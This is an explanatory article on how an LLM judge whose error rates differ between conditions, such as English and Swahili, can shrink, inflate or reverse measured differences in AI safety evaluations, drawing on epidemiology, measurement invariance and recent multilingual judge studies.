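# When the grader's competence varies with the condition being tested in AI evaluations

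## What does it mean for a grader's competence to vary with the condition?

AI evaluations often test how much a language model's behaviour changes when researchers give it the same tasks in two languages, on two subjects or under two prompts. The answers are free text and a study may collect thousands of them, so researchers usually have another language model, called a judge, label them. If the judge makes different mistakes in the two conditions, the reported difference reflects both the model's behaviour and the judge's errors.

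For example, *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports how OpenAI's GPT-4o graded 3,150 responses to harmful requests in ten languages as safe, unsafe or invalid. The responses came from Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. GPT-4o marked 9 of 314 English responses (about 3%) and 129 of 311 Swahili responses (about 41%) as unsafe.

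We can't tell from the two rates alone why they differ. The model may behave differently in Swahili, the judge may err differently in Swahili, the Swahili requests may not be the same test as the English ones, or all three may be true at once.

### Three explanations of one gap

The natural reading is that the model is less safe in Swahili, and readings like this are often right. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of two open-weight models in ten languages by government AI safety bodies, including those of Singapore, Japan and Kenya. It attributes over 80% of the mismatches between English and non-English verdicts to real differences in what the models wrote, not to the subjectivity of the human annotators.

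Even a real difference in behaviour needs to be interpreted with some care, though. GPT-4o called 94 of the Swahili responses invalid and none of the English ones. Excluding the invalid responses raises the Swahili unsafe rate from 41% to 59%. A "safe" label can also hide a model's inability to write the harmful answer. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) examined the answers labelled non-harmful from four small models that had to answer in Chinese or Hindi. An automated check classed 40.0% of those answers as genuine refusals, while in 51.5% the model said it had difficulty with the language or wrote something unusable.

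The judge may instead read Swahili less well than English. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares model answers in the two languages, gives a small example. Its judge treated the English "they're still learning" and the Swahili "ni utoto tu" ("it is just childishness") as similar in meaning. A native speaker marked them dissimilar because *utoto* is harsher.

The Llama study checked GPT-4o's grading against a second judge, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which labelled 8 responses unsafe in English and 133 in Swahili, close to GPT-4o's count. Humans also labelled 300 responses from the study's fine-tuned models, and rated 136 unsafe where GPT-4o rated 150 unsafe. But those totals cover ten languages, with thirty responses in each, so they don't show whether the surplus of 14 was spread evenly across the languages or was almost all in Swahili. Grading error alone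 probably couldn't produce a gap of nearly 39 points, but it might produce one of four or five.

Even a faithful translation can change what a test item tests. One prompt in the joint exercise depended on *The Waste Land* being under copyright. The Canadian team that handled Cantonese pointed out that the copyright had expired in 2016 under Canadian law, so the prompt no longer asked for anything illegal.

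In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) measured how common such shifts are in two translated benchmarks, one of school mathematics (MGSM) and one of general knowledge (Global MMLU). They ran about a hundred models on each. For each language, they used the most stable questions to estimate how much harder the language was overall, then looked for questions that had become harder or easier relative to that estimate. In Swahili, 63% of the mathematics questions they tested and 69% of the knowledge questions had shifted significantly relative to English. These benchmarks have answer keys, so a judge's grasp of Swahili cannot explain the result. The models all had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and it is not known whether safety prompts shift as much.

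Items can also fail to match across conditions within one language. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked models about invented films, cities and scientists under several follow-up prompts to see which ones drew false claims. One prompt permitted the model to answer as if the thing existed. Making a claim about an invented film is a failure under the neutral prompt, but this prompt allows it, so better grading cannot make the two results comparable.

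### What judges and auditors do

A judge takes a response, usually with the prompt and a written rubric, and returns a label or a score. Some judges rate one response at a time and others pick the better of two. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) challenges four beliefs behind the use of language models as judges: that they can stand in for human raters, that they are capable evaluators, that they scale, and that they are cheap. Scale and price are still strong reasons to use them when a study needs 3,150 labels, some for text in Javanese, Bengali and Swahili.

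An auditor is a language model that invents a test scenario, plays the user, and keeps the conversation going to bring out some behaviour, such as deception. Evaluators use auditors because people write such scenarios slowly and a fixed list of prompts contains only what its writers thought of. A judge then usually reads the transcript. An auditor's skill can also vary with the condition. If it writes clumsy Swahili, for example, the model being tested gets a different test in Swahili than in a language the auditor writes well.

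The word "grader" covers any automatic scorer of outputs: a judge, a trained classifier, or a pipeline that mixes fixed rules with a judge.

### Measuring a judge against reference labels

The condition is whatever a study varies on purpose, here the language. The contrast is the difference in a measured rate between two conditions, here nearly 39 points. To find out how often a judge errs, researchers compare its labels with reference labels, which may come from human raters, program tests or a second model. Suppose they do this for 100 Swahili responses and get the following counts (the numbers are invented):

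| | Reference label: unsafe | Reference label: safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: unsafe** | 32 true positives | 12 false positives |
| **Judge: safe** | 8 false negatives | 48 true negatives |

Sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe responses that the judge marks unsafe, here 32 of 40, or 80%. The false-negative rate is the remaining 20%. Specificity is the share of truly safe responses that the judge marks safe, here 48 of 60, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the remaining 20%.

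The word "truly" is too strong, since a reference label can be wrong. Vij and colleagues note that annotators in the joint exercise sometimes changed their verdict when they read the same prompt again.

The judge and the reference agree on 80 of the 100 responses, but luck alone would produce some of that agreement. The judge marks 44% of responses unsafe and the reference 40%. If the two sets of labels had nothing to do with each other, both would still be "unsafe" for 0.44 × 0.40 = 17.6% of responses and "safe" for 0.56 × 0.60 = 33.6%, or 51.2% in all. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the raters actually fill:

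kappa = (0.80 − 0.512) / (1 − 0.512) = 0.59

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In Crayton's study, two model raters agreed on 94 of 96 responses. They would have agreed on about half by chance, so kappa was 0.958.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing ratings and ordered or numerical scales. For scales with several steps, weighted kappa counts a disagreement between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 1 and 2.

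These measures can mislead anyone who compares conditions. Suppose the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay at 80% in English, where only 5% of responses are unsafe. It still agrees with the reference 80% of the time, but kappa falls to 0.22 because chance agreement is high when nearly all responses are safe. So a judge can have a much lower kappa in English than in Swahili while making errors at the same rates in both. Guggenmoos-Holzmann (1996), in *The Meaning of Kappa*, argued that choosing well among chance-corrected measures for two-by-two tables requires considering the setting of the observations. Sensitivity and specificity in each condition are safer for comparing conditions.

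### Poor everywhere, or poor in one place

Error is non-differential when the judge's error rates are the same in the conditions compared, and differential when they are not. This distinction matters more than the amount of error because equal error rates shrink a true difference, while unequal ones can also inflate it, reverse it or create one where none exists.

*Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compared two safety classifiers with human labels, on 50 harmful prompts per language:

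| Language | Qwen Guard, accuracy | Gemma Guard, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 100% | 88% |
| Bengali | 86% | 80% |
| Telugu | 86% | 76% |
| Swahili | 70% | 64% |

Qwen Guard is more accurate than Gemma Guard in every language, but its accuracy falls 30 points from Korean to Swahili, compared with 24 for Gemma Guard. A researcher who picked the grader with the higher average would therefore get the one whose accuracy varies more. Fifty prompts is a small sample, and the human annotators read every response in a Korean machine translation, so some of the apparent Swahili errors may be errors in the reference labels. Accuracy also combines false positives and false negatives, which push a measured rate in opposite directions.

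A single validation figure cannot show whether a grader is less accurate in some conditions than in others. *AfriGuard* (2026), for example, compares refusals in ten African languages with refusals in English, and reports that humans agreed overall with more than 87% of its judge's labels. Agreement of 95% in one language and 79% in another would also average 87%.

Error also differs from inconsistency. A judge is inconsistent if it labels the same response safe on one run and unsafe on the next. Chehbouni and colleagues follow the social sciences in treating such random scatter as a reliability problem and systematic error as a validity problem, and they complain that research on judges has mostly studied reliability. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that score essays, also tests validity separately from stability. Running a judge several times and taking the majority label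 reduces the scatter but doesn't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

The joint exercise found a mistake of this kind. The judge and humans disagreed most often about responses that opened with a warning and then supplied the harmful content anyway, many of which the judge passed as acceptable. Even if a judge passed every such response, whatever the language, its error rates could still differ between languages, because the models may write more of these responses in one language than in another. A judge could therefore be less accurate on Swahili responses without being bad at Swahili, if more of those responses followed this pattern.

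### Two older traditions

This problem is older than AI evaluation. In 1954 the statistician Irwin Bross observed that the chi-square test on a two-by-two table assumes correct classification, and asked how misclassification affects its conclusions. He noted that mistakes are rare when classifying people as alive or dead, but that the risk of a wrong diagnosis varies greatly between diseases.

In *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies* (1968), Gullen, Bearman and Johnson used disease rates in New York and Chicago as an example. Under their stated assumption that the error rates are the same in both cities, they found that classification error never makes the apparent difference between the samples larger than the real one. In 1977, Copeland and colleagues examined the bias that misclassification causes in estimates of relative risk. Crayton cites them and Bross as the source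 of the idea he applies to prompts.

Epidemiologists use the term differential misclassification for errors that are unequal between groups. *Information bias*, a chapter from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), gives the example of women who work night shifts. They may attend breast cancer screening less often, so a study of night work and breast cancer may miss more cancers among them than among other women. The Swahili problem has the same structure, with the language corresponding to night work, the unsafe response to the cancer, and the judge to the screening. Epidemiologists worry most about misclassified exposure, such as errors in recording who worked nights. Evaluators who set the language of a prompt avoid that problem because they know what the language is.

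Psychologists met the same difficulty in mental tests. When two groups score differently, the groups may differ, or the test may work differently for them. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, adopted a definition that he credits to Mellenbergh. A test is measurement invariant if people with the same true level of the trait have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. In symbols:

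F(x | w, v) = F(x | w) for all x, w and v

Here x is the observed score, w the true level of the trait, v the group, and F the distribution function. The groups may differ in w by any amount, but under invariance the group has no effect on the score once w is fixed.

The definition also applies to judges. Let x be the judge's label, w the true status of the response and v the language. With only two labels, invariance means that the judge has equal sensitivity and equal specificity in English and Swahili, which is also called non-differential error. If w is instead the model's tendency to give unsafe help, the definition also covers the test items, because a prompt that changes in translation can change the label while the tendency stays the same.

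*Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) argues against giving language models tests built for humans, and calls invariance a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations. Wu, Li and Zumbo, writing about comparisons between countries, put the burden of proof on whoever makes the comparison and say that comparability "should never be naively assumed". Invariance across one grouping also doesn't guarantee invariance across a finer one. Meredith points out that a test that works the same way for men and women may not do so once each sex is divided by age. By the same logic, a judge with equal overall error rates in English and Swahili may have different error rates in the two languages on medical questions.

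## How do uneven grading errors distort a measured difference?

Suppose that a model gives unsafe answers to 10% of English requests and 14% of Swahili requests. A judge recognises 90% of the unsafe English answers but only 60% of the unsafe Swahili ones, and in both languages it wrongly marks 5% of the safe answers as unsafe. These numbers are invented. With 1,000 answers in each language, the judge would produce the following counts:

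| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe answers | 100 | 140 |
| Unsafe answers the judge misses | 10 | 56 |
| Truly safe answers | 900 | 860 |
| Safe answers the judge marks unsafe | 45 | 43 |
| **All answers the judge marks unsafe** | **135** | **127** |

The study would report an unsafe rate of 13.5% in English and 12.7% in Swahili, so the model would appear 0.8 points safer in Swahili when it is actually 4 points less safe. An ordinary validation would cause little concern, because the judge labels about 92% of all answers correctly (94.5% in English and 90.1% in Swahili).

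### The measured rate and its bias

Let p_j be the true rate in condition j, α_j the judge's false-positive rate and β_j its false-negative rate. The judge catches a share 1 − β_j of the true positives and adds a share α_j of the true negatives:

measured rate in j = (1 − β_j)p_j + α_j(1 − p_j)

For Swahili this is 0.60 × 0.14 + 0.05 × 0.86 = 0.127. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* applies the same formula to diagnosis codes in patient records, using an example sensitivity of 70% and specificity of 90%. At those values, a disease that 10% of patients have would appear in the records of 16%.

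Subtracting the true rate p_j from the measured rate leaves the signed bias:

b_j = α_j(1 − p_j) − β_j p_j

False positives raise the measured score and false negatives lower it. In English, the judge's false positives add 4.5 points and its false negatives subtract 1.0, for a bias of +3.5. In Swahili, false positives add 4.3 points and false negatives subtract 5.6, for a bias of −1.3.

Each measured rate is the true rate plus its bias. So for any two conditions a and c, as Crayton derives for pairs of prompts:

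measured contrast − true contrast = b_a − b_c

Here the right-hand side is −1.3 − 3.5 = −4.8 points, which turns a true gap of +4 into a measured gap of −0.8. The identity is exact, whatever the cause of the judge's errors.

It also shows that a grader with high overall accuracy can still distort a measured difference. If all the errors in one condition are false positives and all the errors in the other are false negatives, the measured difference is off by the sum of the two error rates. With equal numbers of answers in each condition, that sum is twice the pooled error rate, so a pooled accuracy of 92% still allows a distortion of up to about 16 points.

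The judge can also create a gap where none exists. If the true rate were 10% in both languages, the judge would report 13.5% in English and 10.5% in Swahili. The model would appear 3 percentage points safer in Swahili even though it behaved identically in both languages.

### When error only shrinks a difference

Now suppose the judge has the same sensitivity (0.90) and specificity (0.95) in Swahili and English, and the true rates are 10% and 20%. The measured rates are then 13.5% and 22.0%, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 8.5.

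Rearranging the formula for the measured rate explains the shrinkage:

measured rate in j = α_j + J_j p_j

J is the Youden index, sensitivity plus specificity minus one. It is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one whose labels carry no information, and 0.85 here. When α and J are the same in both conditions, α cancels in the subtraction and the measured difference is J times the true difference. Since J cannot exceed 1, equal error rates cannot enlarge a difference, a result Gullen, Bearman and Johnson reached for disease rates in two cities. Equal error rates also cannot reverse a difference as long as J is positive.

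Uneven grading errors can erase the measured difference. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the extreme case of a judge that marks every response correct. The judge's J is 0, and every model gets a reported accuracy of 100%, however good or bad it is.

Equal error rates change the measured difference because they produce unequal bias when the true rates differ. At a true rate of 10%, the judge can mislabel 90 safe answers in every hundred as unsafe but can miss only 10 unsafe ones, so the bias is +3.5 points. At 20%, there are fewer safe answers to mislabel and more unsafe ones to miss, so the bias falls to +2.0. The measured difference is therefore 1.5 points smaller than the true one. This judge has no bias at a true rate of one third, and it undercounts at any higher rate. A researcher who measured its bias in one condition and subtracted the same amount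 in another would get the second condition wrong, even though the judge had the same error rates in both.

Equal error rates shrink a difference on average over many studies. According to the IARC chapter, chance can still push a single study's result away from zero, though this becomes less likely as the sample grows.

Grading errors affect ratios differently from differences. Cappelleri and Chambers (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes*, work through a hypothetical trial in which 80% of treated patients and 40% of the others respond, a true ratio of 2. If the test for a response never gives a false positive, the measured ratio stays at 2 however many responders the test misses, while the measured difference shrinks in proportion to the test's sensitivity. False positives lower the ratio because they add to both rates. With a specificity of 95% and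 perfect sensitivity, the measured ratio falls to 1.88.

Ratios between the rates of rare events are distorted more. *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies Affects Estimation* gives an example with true rates of 10% and 5% and the same error rates as the English judge here, in which the ratio drops from 2 to 1.46. Cappelleri and Chambers reanalysed a trial of sildenafil (Viagra) in which treated men were 3.5 times as likely as men on placebo to score in the normal range on a questionnaire. The questionnaire's specificity was 88%, and allowing for its errors raised the ratio to almost 19. A finding that a model is "twice as likely" to misbehave in one language is therefore very sensitive to false positives if the behaviour is rare.

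### When error can reverse a difference

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, studies what happens when developers compare a new version of a coding agent with the old one and use the same judge for both. Li's first proposition separates shrinkage from the effect of uneven error. With English as the baseline, it can be written for the present example as:

measured contrast = J_English × true contrast + δ

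δ = (change in sensitivity) × p_Swahili + (change in α) × (1 − p_Swahili)

The changes run from English to Swahili. Sensitivity falls by 30 points and α stays the same, so δ is −0.30 × 14 = −4.2 points. Shrinkage alone would have left 0.85 × 4 = +3.4 points of the true gap, and the sum is −0.8. (With Swahili as the baseline the two parts would be −3.0 and +2.2, so the split depends on the choice of baseline but the total doesn't.)

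If the judge is better than chance in the baseline condition, the measured difference reverses only if δ has the opposite sign to the true contrast and is larger in size than J times that contrast. In the example, the gap reverses because Swahili sensitivity falls by 30 points, which exceeds the 24-point threshold.

If δ has the same sign as the true contrast, it can inflate the gap instead. If the judge had been weak in English and strong in Swahili, the 4-point gap would have appeared as 6.4 points. The IARC chapter describes such a case among firefighters, who probably get more medical screening than the general population. Studies may therefore find more prostate cancer among them even if the work doesn't cause it.

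A judge's errors can differ between conditions even when J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) stays the same. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) proposes J, and the change in J between the models compared, as diagnostics for unreliable corrected estimates, and reports a case in which the sign of a comparison reversed. But suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 in English, and 0.95 and 0.90 in Swahili. J is 0.85 in both languages, yet the judge adds 5 points to the Swahili rate relative to the English one, so sensitivity and specificity have to be compared separately.

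The same reasoning applies to numerical scores, except that an error that is the same in both conditions can enlarge a difference. Suppose the judge's score is a fixed shift plus a slope times the true score. The shift cancels if it is the same in both conditions, but adds directly to the measured difference if it occurs in only one. A slope shared by both conditions multiplies the true gap, as J does, but it can be greater than 1. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) simulates judges that avoid the ends of the scale, with a slope of 0.80, and judges that overuse them, with a slope of 1.20. A slope of 1.20 would turn a true gap of 0.5 into 0.6.

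### Why small differences are the most exposed

The condition for a reversal compares δ with the size of the true contrast. A small contrast therefore needs only a small unevenness in the judge to change sign. Keeping the judge and the English rate of 10% fixed, the measured gap changes with the true Swahili rate as follows:

| True Swahili rate | True gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | −3.0 |
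| 14% | +4 | −0.8 |
| 20% | +10 | +2.5 |
| 40% | +30 | +13.5 |

The measured gap turns positive only once the true Swahili rate passes about 15.5%. The error in points is largest in the bottom row, where the judge misses the most unsafe answers, but the measured gap there still correctly shows which language is worse. A small true gap can be measured with the wrong sign, which matters when comparing successive versions of a model, because they often differ by only a few points.

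How much unevenness it takes to distort a measured difference also depends on how common the behaviour is. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, asks when a company can launch a product change based on automatic grading, without a live experiment. The judge in his example has the same sensitivity and specificity as the English judge here. The change raises the true share of good outputs from 63% to 65%. If the judge's sensitivity is 3 points lower on the new version's outputs, the 2-point improvement appears as a 0.25-point decline.

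Such a small drop is enough because sensitivity affects only the outputs that are actually positive, which make up 65% of the new version's outputs. In the Swahili example they make up 14%, so a 3-point drop would move the measured rate by only 0.4 points. When a behaviour is rare, false positives matter far more than missed cases. If 1% of answers are unsafe in both languages and the judge's specificity is 95% in one and 92% in the other, the measured rates are about 5.9% and 8.8%, a false gap three times as large as the true rate. Many safety evaluations look for rare behaviours, so a small difference in specificity can distort their results more than a larger difference in sensitivity.

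Schultzberg also shows that δ can be no larger than the change in sensitivity or the change in specificity between conditions, whichever is larger. If an evaluator could establish that neither changes by more than 2 points, uneven error could account for at most 2 points of the measured difference.

Collecting more answers doesn't correct this distortion. In another of Schultzberg's calculations, the new version is truly 1.6 points better than an old version with a 60% success rate, and the judge's sensitivity is again 3 points lower for the new version. With 1,000 tasks per version, the measured difference has the wrong sign 58% of the time. More tasks would raise that share because the average measured difference is negative. In the Swahili example, the gap of −0.8 points would be statistically indistinguishable from zero in a study with 1,000 answers per language. With 20,000 per language,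 the 95% confidence interval would run from about −1.5 to −0.1, which excludes zero, so the model would appear safer in Swahili.

### A weak judge or harder items?

A judge that reads English and Swahili equally well could still have a sensitivity of 90% in English and 60% in Swahili, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the judge reads Swahili badly.

Suppose the study puts the same 1,000 requests to the model in both languages. The model answers 50 of them unsafely in both languages, 50 only in English and 90 only in Swahili, so the true rates are again 10% and 14%. Suppose also that the 90 requests are about chemistry, where the judge misses many unsafe answers in any language, and that the 50 answered unsafely only in English are easy to grade. For any given request, the judge's error rates don't depend on the language.

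Li's fourth proposition gives the measured contrast for a judge like this:

measured contrast = (N₊J₊ − N₋J₋) / N

N is the number of requests. N₊ is the number on which only the Swahili answer is unsafe, and J₊ is the judge's average Youden index on those. N₋ and J₋ are the same quantities for requests on which only the English answer is unsafe. Requests with the same true label in both languages drop out, because the judge is equally likely to mark either answer unsafe. If J₊ is 0.4 on the 90 requests and J₋ is 0.9 on the 50, the measured contrast is (36 − 45) / 1,000, or −0.9 points. The true gap is +4 points, so the sign has changed again, even though the judge has no particular difficulty with Swahili.

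If J were the same on both groups of requests, grading errors would only shrink the contrast. They would multiply it by the judge's J on the requests where the two answers differ, not by its average J. A judge that does well on most of the test can still greatly shrink the contrast if those requests are hard to grade.

A table of error rates by language wouldn't show the cause. If the judge's false-positive rate is 5% throughout and its sensitivity is 90% on the requests that the model answers unsafely in both languages, its overall sensitivity is 92.5% in English and 61% in Swahili, almost the same as in the original example. Li therefore distinguishes a judge whose overall error rates are equal between conditions from one whose error rates are equal between conditions on each task, given the true outcome. Neither property implies the other, since errors tied to the condition can also cancel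 out in the overall rates.

The cause of the uneven errors doesn't affect the reported contrast, because the signed-bias identity holds either way. It does affect the remedy, since improving the judge's chemistry would reduce this distortion but improving its Swahili would not. It also affects whether a validation can be reused, because a new set of requests may contain a different share of hard ones.

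Li separates the two causes by looking at how the judge graded other agents on the same tasks when their attempts had the same true outcome. Li uses those grades to predict the error that the mix of tasks alone would produce, and attributes the rest to the agent. On coding tasks, both parts were present and the agent-specific part was larger. The method needs more than two conditions, so a study that put the same requests in ten languages could use it, but not one that compared only English and Swahili. Li cautions that the split is a prediction and doesn't identify causes.

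The mix of responses can vary as well as the mix of requests, as in the Llama study, where GPT-4o called many Swahili responses invalid but no English ones. Suppose a judge can only label answers safe or unsafe, and in both languages it labels as unsafe 90% of unsafe answers, 5% of clear safe answers and 20% of garbled but harmless answers. If 10% of answers are unsafe in each language, and another 30% are garbled in Swahili only, the judge reports an unsafe rate of 13.5% in English and 18% in Swahili. Its error rate on each kind of answer is the same in both languages, but its overall false-positive rate is 5% in English and 10% in Swahili, because a third of the harmless Swahili answers are garbled.

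### Pipelines that call a second judge

The pipeline in Crayton's study uses fixed rules to label clear responses and sends ambiguous ones to a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. This saves money, but the share of ambiguous responses can differ between conditions. Crayton writes the signed bias of such a pipeline as:

b_j = q_j e_j1 + (1 − q_j) e_j0

Here q_j is the share of responses in condition j that go to the second judge, e_j1 is the average signed error on those responses, and e_j0 is the average signed error on the responses the rules label. The bias can differ between conditions because either error differs, or just because q_j does.

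Crayton's audit of 550 deliberately difficult responses gives realistic values for these errors, using another model's labels as the reference. The rules graded 286 of the responses, with 28 false positives and 17 false negatives, a signed error of +3.8 points. The second judge graded the other 264, with 24 false positives and 41 false negatives, a signed error of −6.4 points. The two errors nearly cancel over the whole sample, leaving −1.1 points.

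The errors on the two routes would not cancel equally in every condition. If 30% of one prompt's responses and 60% of another's went to the second judge, and the errors on each route stayed the same, the biases would be +0.8 and −2.3 points. The measured difference between the prompts would be off by about 3 points, even though the rules and the judge had treated both prompts the same way. Crayton warns that the harder responses go to the second judge, so its larger error doesn't show that it grades worse than the rules would have on those responses.

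When the test compares two languages, the share of responses that reach the second judge and the rate of grading errors are both likely to vary. A list of English refusal phrases will match many English responses but hardly any Swahili ones, so the second judge would grade most of the Swahili responses and few of the English ones. Any weakness it had in Swahili would add to the distortion caused by this routing.

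## How differently do judges grade in different languages?

Researchers can test whether a judge treats two languages differently by giving it the same answers in both. Any difference in the grades must then come from the judge or the translation, since the model under test plays no part. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, ran this test in 23 languages and found that most got higher scores than English. Other researchers have found that judges make more mistakes outside English, or that their verdicts on the same answer change from one language to the next. These separate faults distort comparisons between languages in different ways.

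### The same answers, different scores

Zhou and colleagues used RewardBench, a set of English prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and M-RewardBench, a professional translation of the same material into 22 other languages. The prompts cover ordinary chat, harder chat questions, reasoning and safety. The graders scored only the worse answers, 400 in each language, because scores for the better ones bunch near the top of the scale.

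Four of the eight graders were prompted judges that rated each answer from 1 to 5: Aya Expanse 32B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 70B and M-Prometheus 14B, which its developers trained for multilingual grading. The other four were reward models, which learn from human preferences to give any answer a continuous score. Some of the averages were:

| Language | Prompted judges (1–5) | Reward models (standardised) |
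|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.71 | +0.22 |
| Greek | 3.51 | +0.54 |
| Hebrew | 3.44 | +0.29 |
| Ukrainian | 3.37 | +0.21 |
| English | 3.25 | −0.54 |
| French | 3.23 | −0.30 |
| Italian | 3.20 | −0.07 |

The prompted judges' averages span about half a point, but a single judge's averages can differ more between languages. Llama 3.1 gave the harder chat answers an average of 4.04 in Hindi and 3.01 in English.

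Languages with less text on the web tended to get higher scores. Zhou and colleagues estimated the amount of text from each language's share of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. For the reward models, the rank correlation between that share and the average score was −0.81, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. The association was weaker for the prompted judges.

The prompted judges received their instructions in the language of the answer, so the translated instructions may have affected their scores. Translation can't fully explain the pattern, because it was stronger in the reward models, which received no instructions.

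The result is less general than the paper's title suggests. All 23 languages are high- or mid-resource by the paper's classification, and neither Swahili nor Telugu is among them, so the trend may not hold for languages with much less text. The graders also agreed mainly on which languages scored highest and lowest. For some pairs of graders, average scores by language were almost uncorrelated.

On the safety prompts, the prompted judges didn't favour other languages over English. Twelve of the 22 other languages averaged lower than English, and M-Prometheus gave the Arabic answers 1.67 and the English ones 2.43. But the reward models scored the English safety answers lower than those in any other language. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a particular judge is lenient in a language just because judges are lenient in it on average.

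### Why ranking tests miss a shifted scale

Developers usually validate these graders by pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the grader scores the better answer above the worse one. Suppose that a grader's score is the sum of a part that depends on the answer x and a shift that depends on the language ℓ:

score(x, ℓ) = s(x) + b(ℓ)

Both answers in a pair are in the same language, so the shift disappears when the grader compares them:

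score(better, ℓ) − score(worse, ℓ) = s(better) − s(worse)

The shift b(ℓ) does not affect pairwise accuracy. But if a researcher accepts every answer that scores above a cutoff T, an answer x in language ℓ passes when s(x) > T − b(ℓ), so a higher shift lowers the effective cutoff.

One of the prompts was "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" In both English and Ukrainian, the reward model Skywork-LLaMA ranked the answer that challenged the premise above the one that accepted it. The lower-ranked answer scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so with the same cutoff it failed in English and passed in Ukrainian. Across the safety prompts, this model accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones, and its pairwise accuracy was 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian.

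Zhou and colleagues set the cutoff at the median score and compared the languages accepted most and least often. For the reward models, the gap was 20 points on reasoning, 34 on ordinary chat, 37 on safety and 43 on the harder chat questions. The abstract reports the 43-point gap alongside pairwise accuracy above 90%, but the paper tabulates accuracy by language only for ordinary chat and safety, where the graders averaged 80% to 91%. The gap of up to 34 points among results with accuracy above 95% is better matched to its accuracy figure.

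Pairwise accuracy detects some language effects. The reward model URM-LLaMA ranked 97% of the English chat pairs correctly but only 56% of the Hebrew ones. A shifted scale can't cause this gap, because it doesn't change the order of the answers.

When a cutoff turns scores into labels, a shift in scores between languages becomes a difference in error rates. If answers that score below the cutoff are labeled unsafe, a grader that scores every answer higher in one language will miss more unsafe answers and wrongly flag fewer safe ones. Both changes lower the measured unsafe rate, so the model looks safer in that language.

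Zhou and colleagues conclude that harmful content in lower-resource languages is more likely to pass a safety filter. Their data only partly support this, because some of the safety prompts come from XSTest, a test for needless refusals. The worse answer is therefore sometimes a refusal of a harmless request, and a judge that scores such a refusal generously isn't letting harmful content through.

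They also tried subtracting from each score the difference between its language's average and the overall average. This reduced the reward models' acceptance gap from 33.4 to 11.6 points on average. Some of the gap remained because scores are more spread out in some languages than in others, with a standard deviation of 5.92 in English and 4.69 in Persian. Some answers also scored unusually high or low in particular languages, which can't be corrected by shifting all of a language's scores by the same amount.

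The correction works here because the answers are the same in every language, so any difference in the average scores must be error. In an ordinary evaluation, the model writes different answers in each language, and subtracting each language's average would remove any true difference in quality along with the error. An evaluator would have to estimate the error for each language on translated answers, then assume that it also applies to the answers the model wrote.

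### Does uncertainty make judges lenient?

Language models usually perform worse in languages with less training text, but that alone doesn't explain why they would give higher scores in those languages. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a grader applies a looser standard in languages where it is less certain what good text looks like.

To test this, they measured how surprising each answer was to the base model underneath each reward model. For an answer made up of tokens (words or pieces of words) t₁ to t_T, given the prompt c, the surprise is:

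NLL = −Σ log P(t_j | earlier tokens, c)

The sum is larger when the model assigns the tokens lower probabilities. When Zhou and colleagues averaged over all four reward models, languages with more surprising text had higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81. For single reward models, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.67, and the lowest was not statistically significant.

The measure has a weakness because models split text into more tokens in some languages than in others. For one base model, the total surprise was 2.6 times as high in Hebrew as in English, but the surprise per token was nearly equal (34.0 and 33.5). The total therefore mostly reflects the number of tokens, and a grader that simply favoured longer sequences would produce the same correlation. Zhou and colleagues defend the total by arguing that dividing by the number of tokens hides the difficulty they want to measure.

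Their other measures of uncertainty avoid this problem. They had the Qwen and Llama judges reason about each answer five times and measured how much the five judgments differed in meaning. Scores were again higher in languages where the judgments differed more, with correlations of 0.68 for Qwen and 0.65 for Llama. Across individual answers, the correlations were only 0.19 and 0.24.

Uncertainty does not fully explain the leniency. Even after accounting for how surprising an answer was, knowing its language helped to predict its score, to a statistically significant degree, in 15 of the 16 combinations of reward model and prompt category. If uncertainty were the full explanation, more surprising answers would also score higher within a single language, but they often didn't. On the harder chat questions, one reward model gave more surprising answers higher scores and another gave them lower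 scores, in all 23 languages.

Judges tend to be more lenient in languages where they are more uncertain, but the experiments don't show that the uncertainty causes the leniency. Some of the effect comes from the language itself, and Zhou and colleagues don't identify what that part is.

Human ratings provide some separate evidence of this leniency. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of research that uses judges outside English, cites a 2024 study by Hada and colleagues of GPT-4's grading in nine languages. GPT-4 tended to give high scores when human raters disagreed, most of all in lower-resource languages and those that don't use the Latin alphabet.

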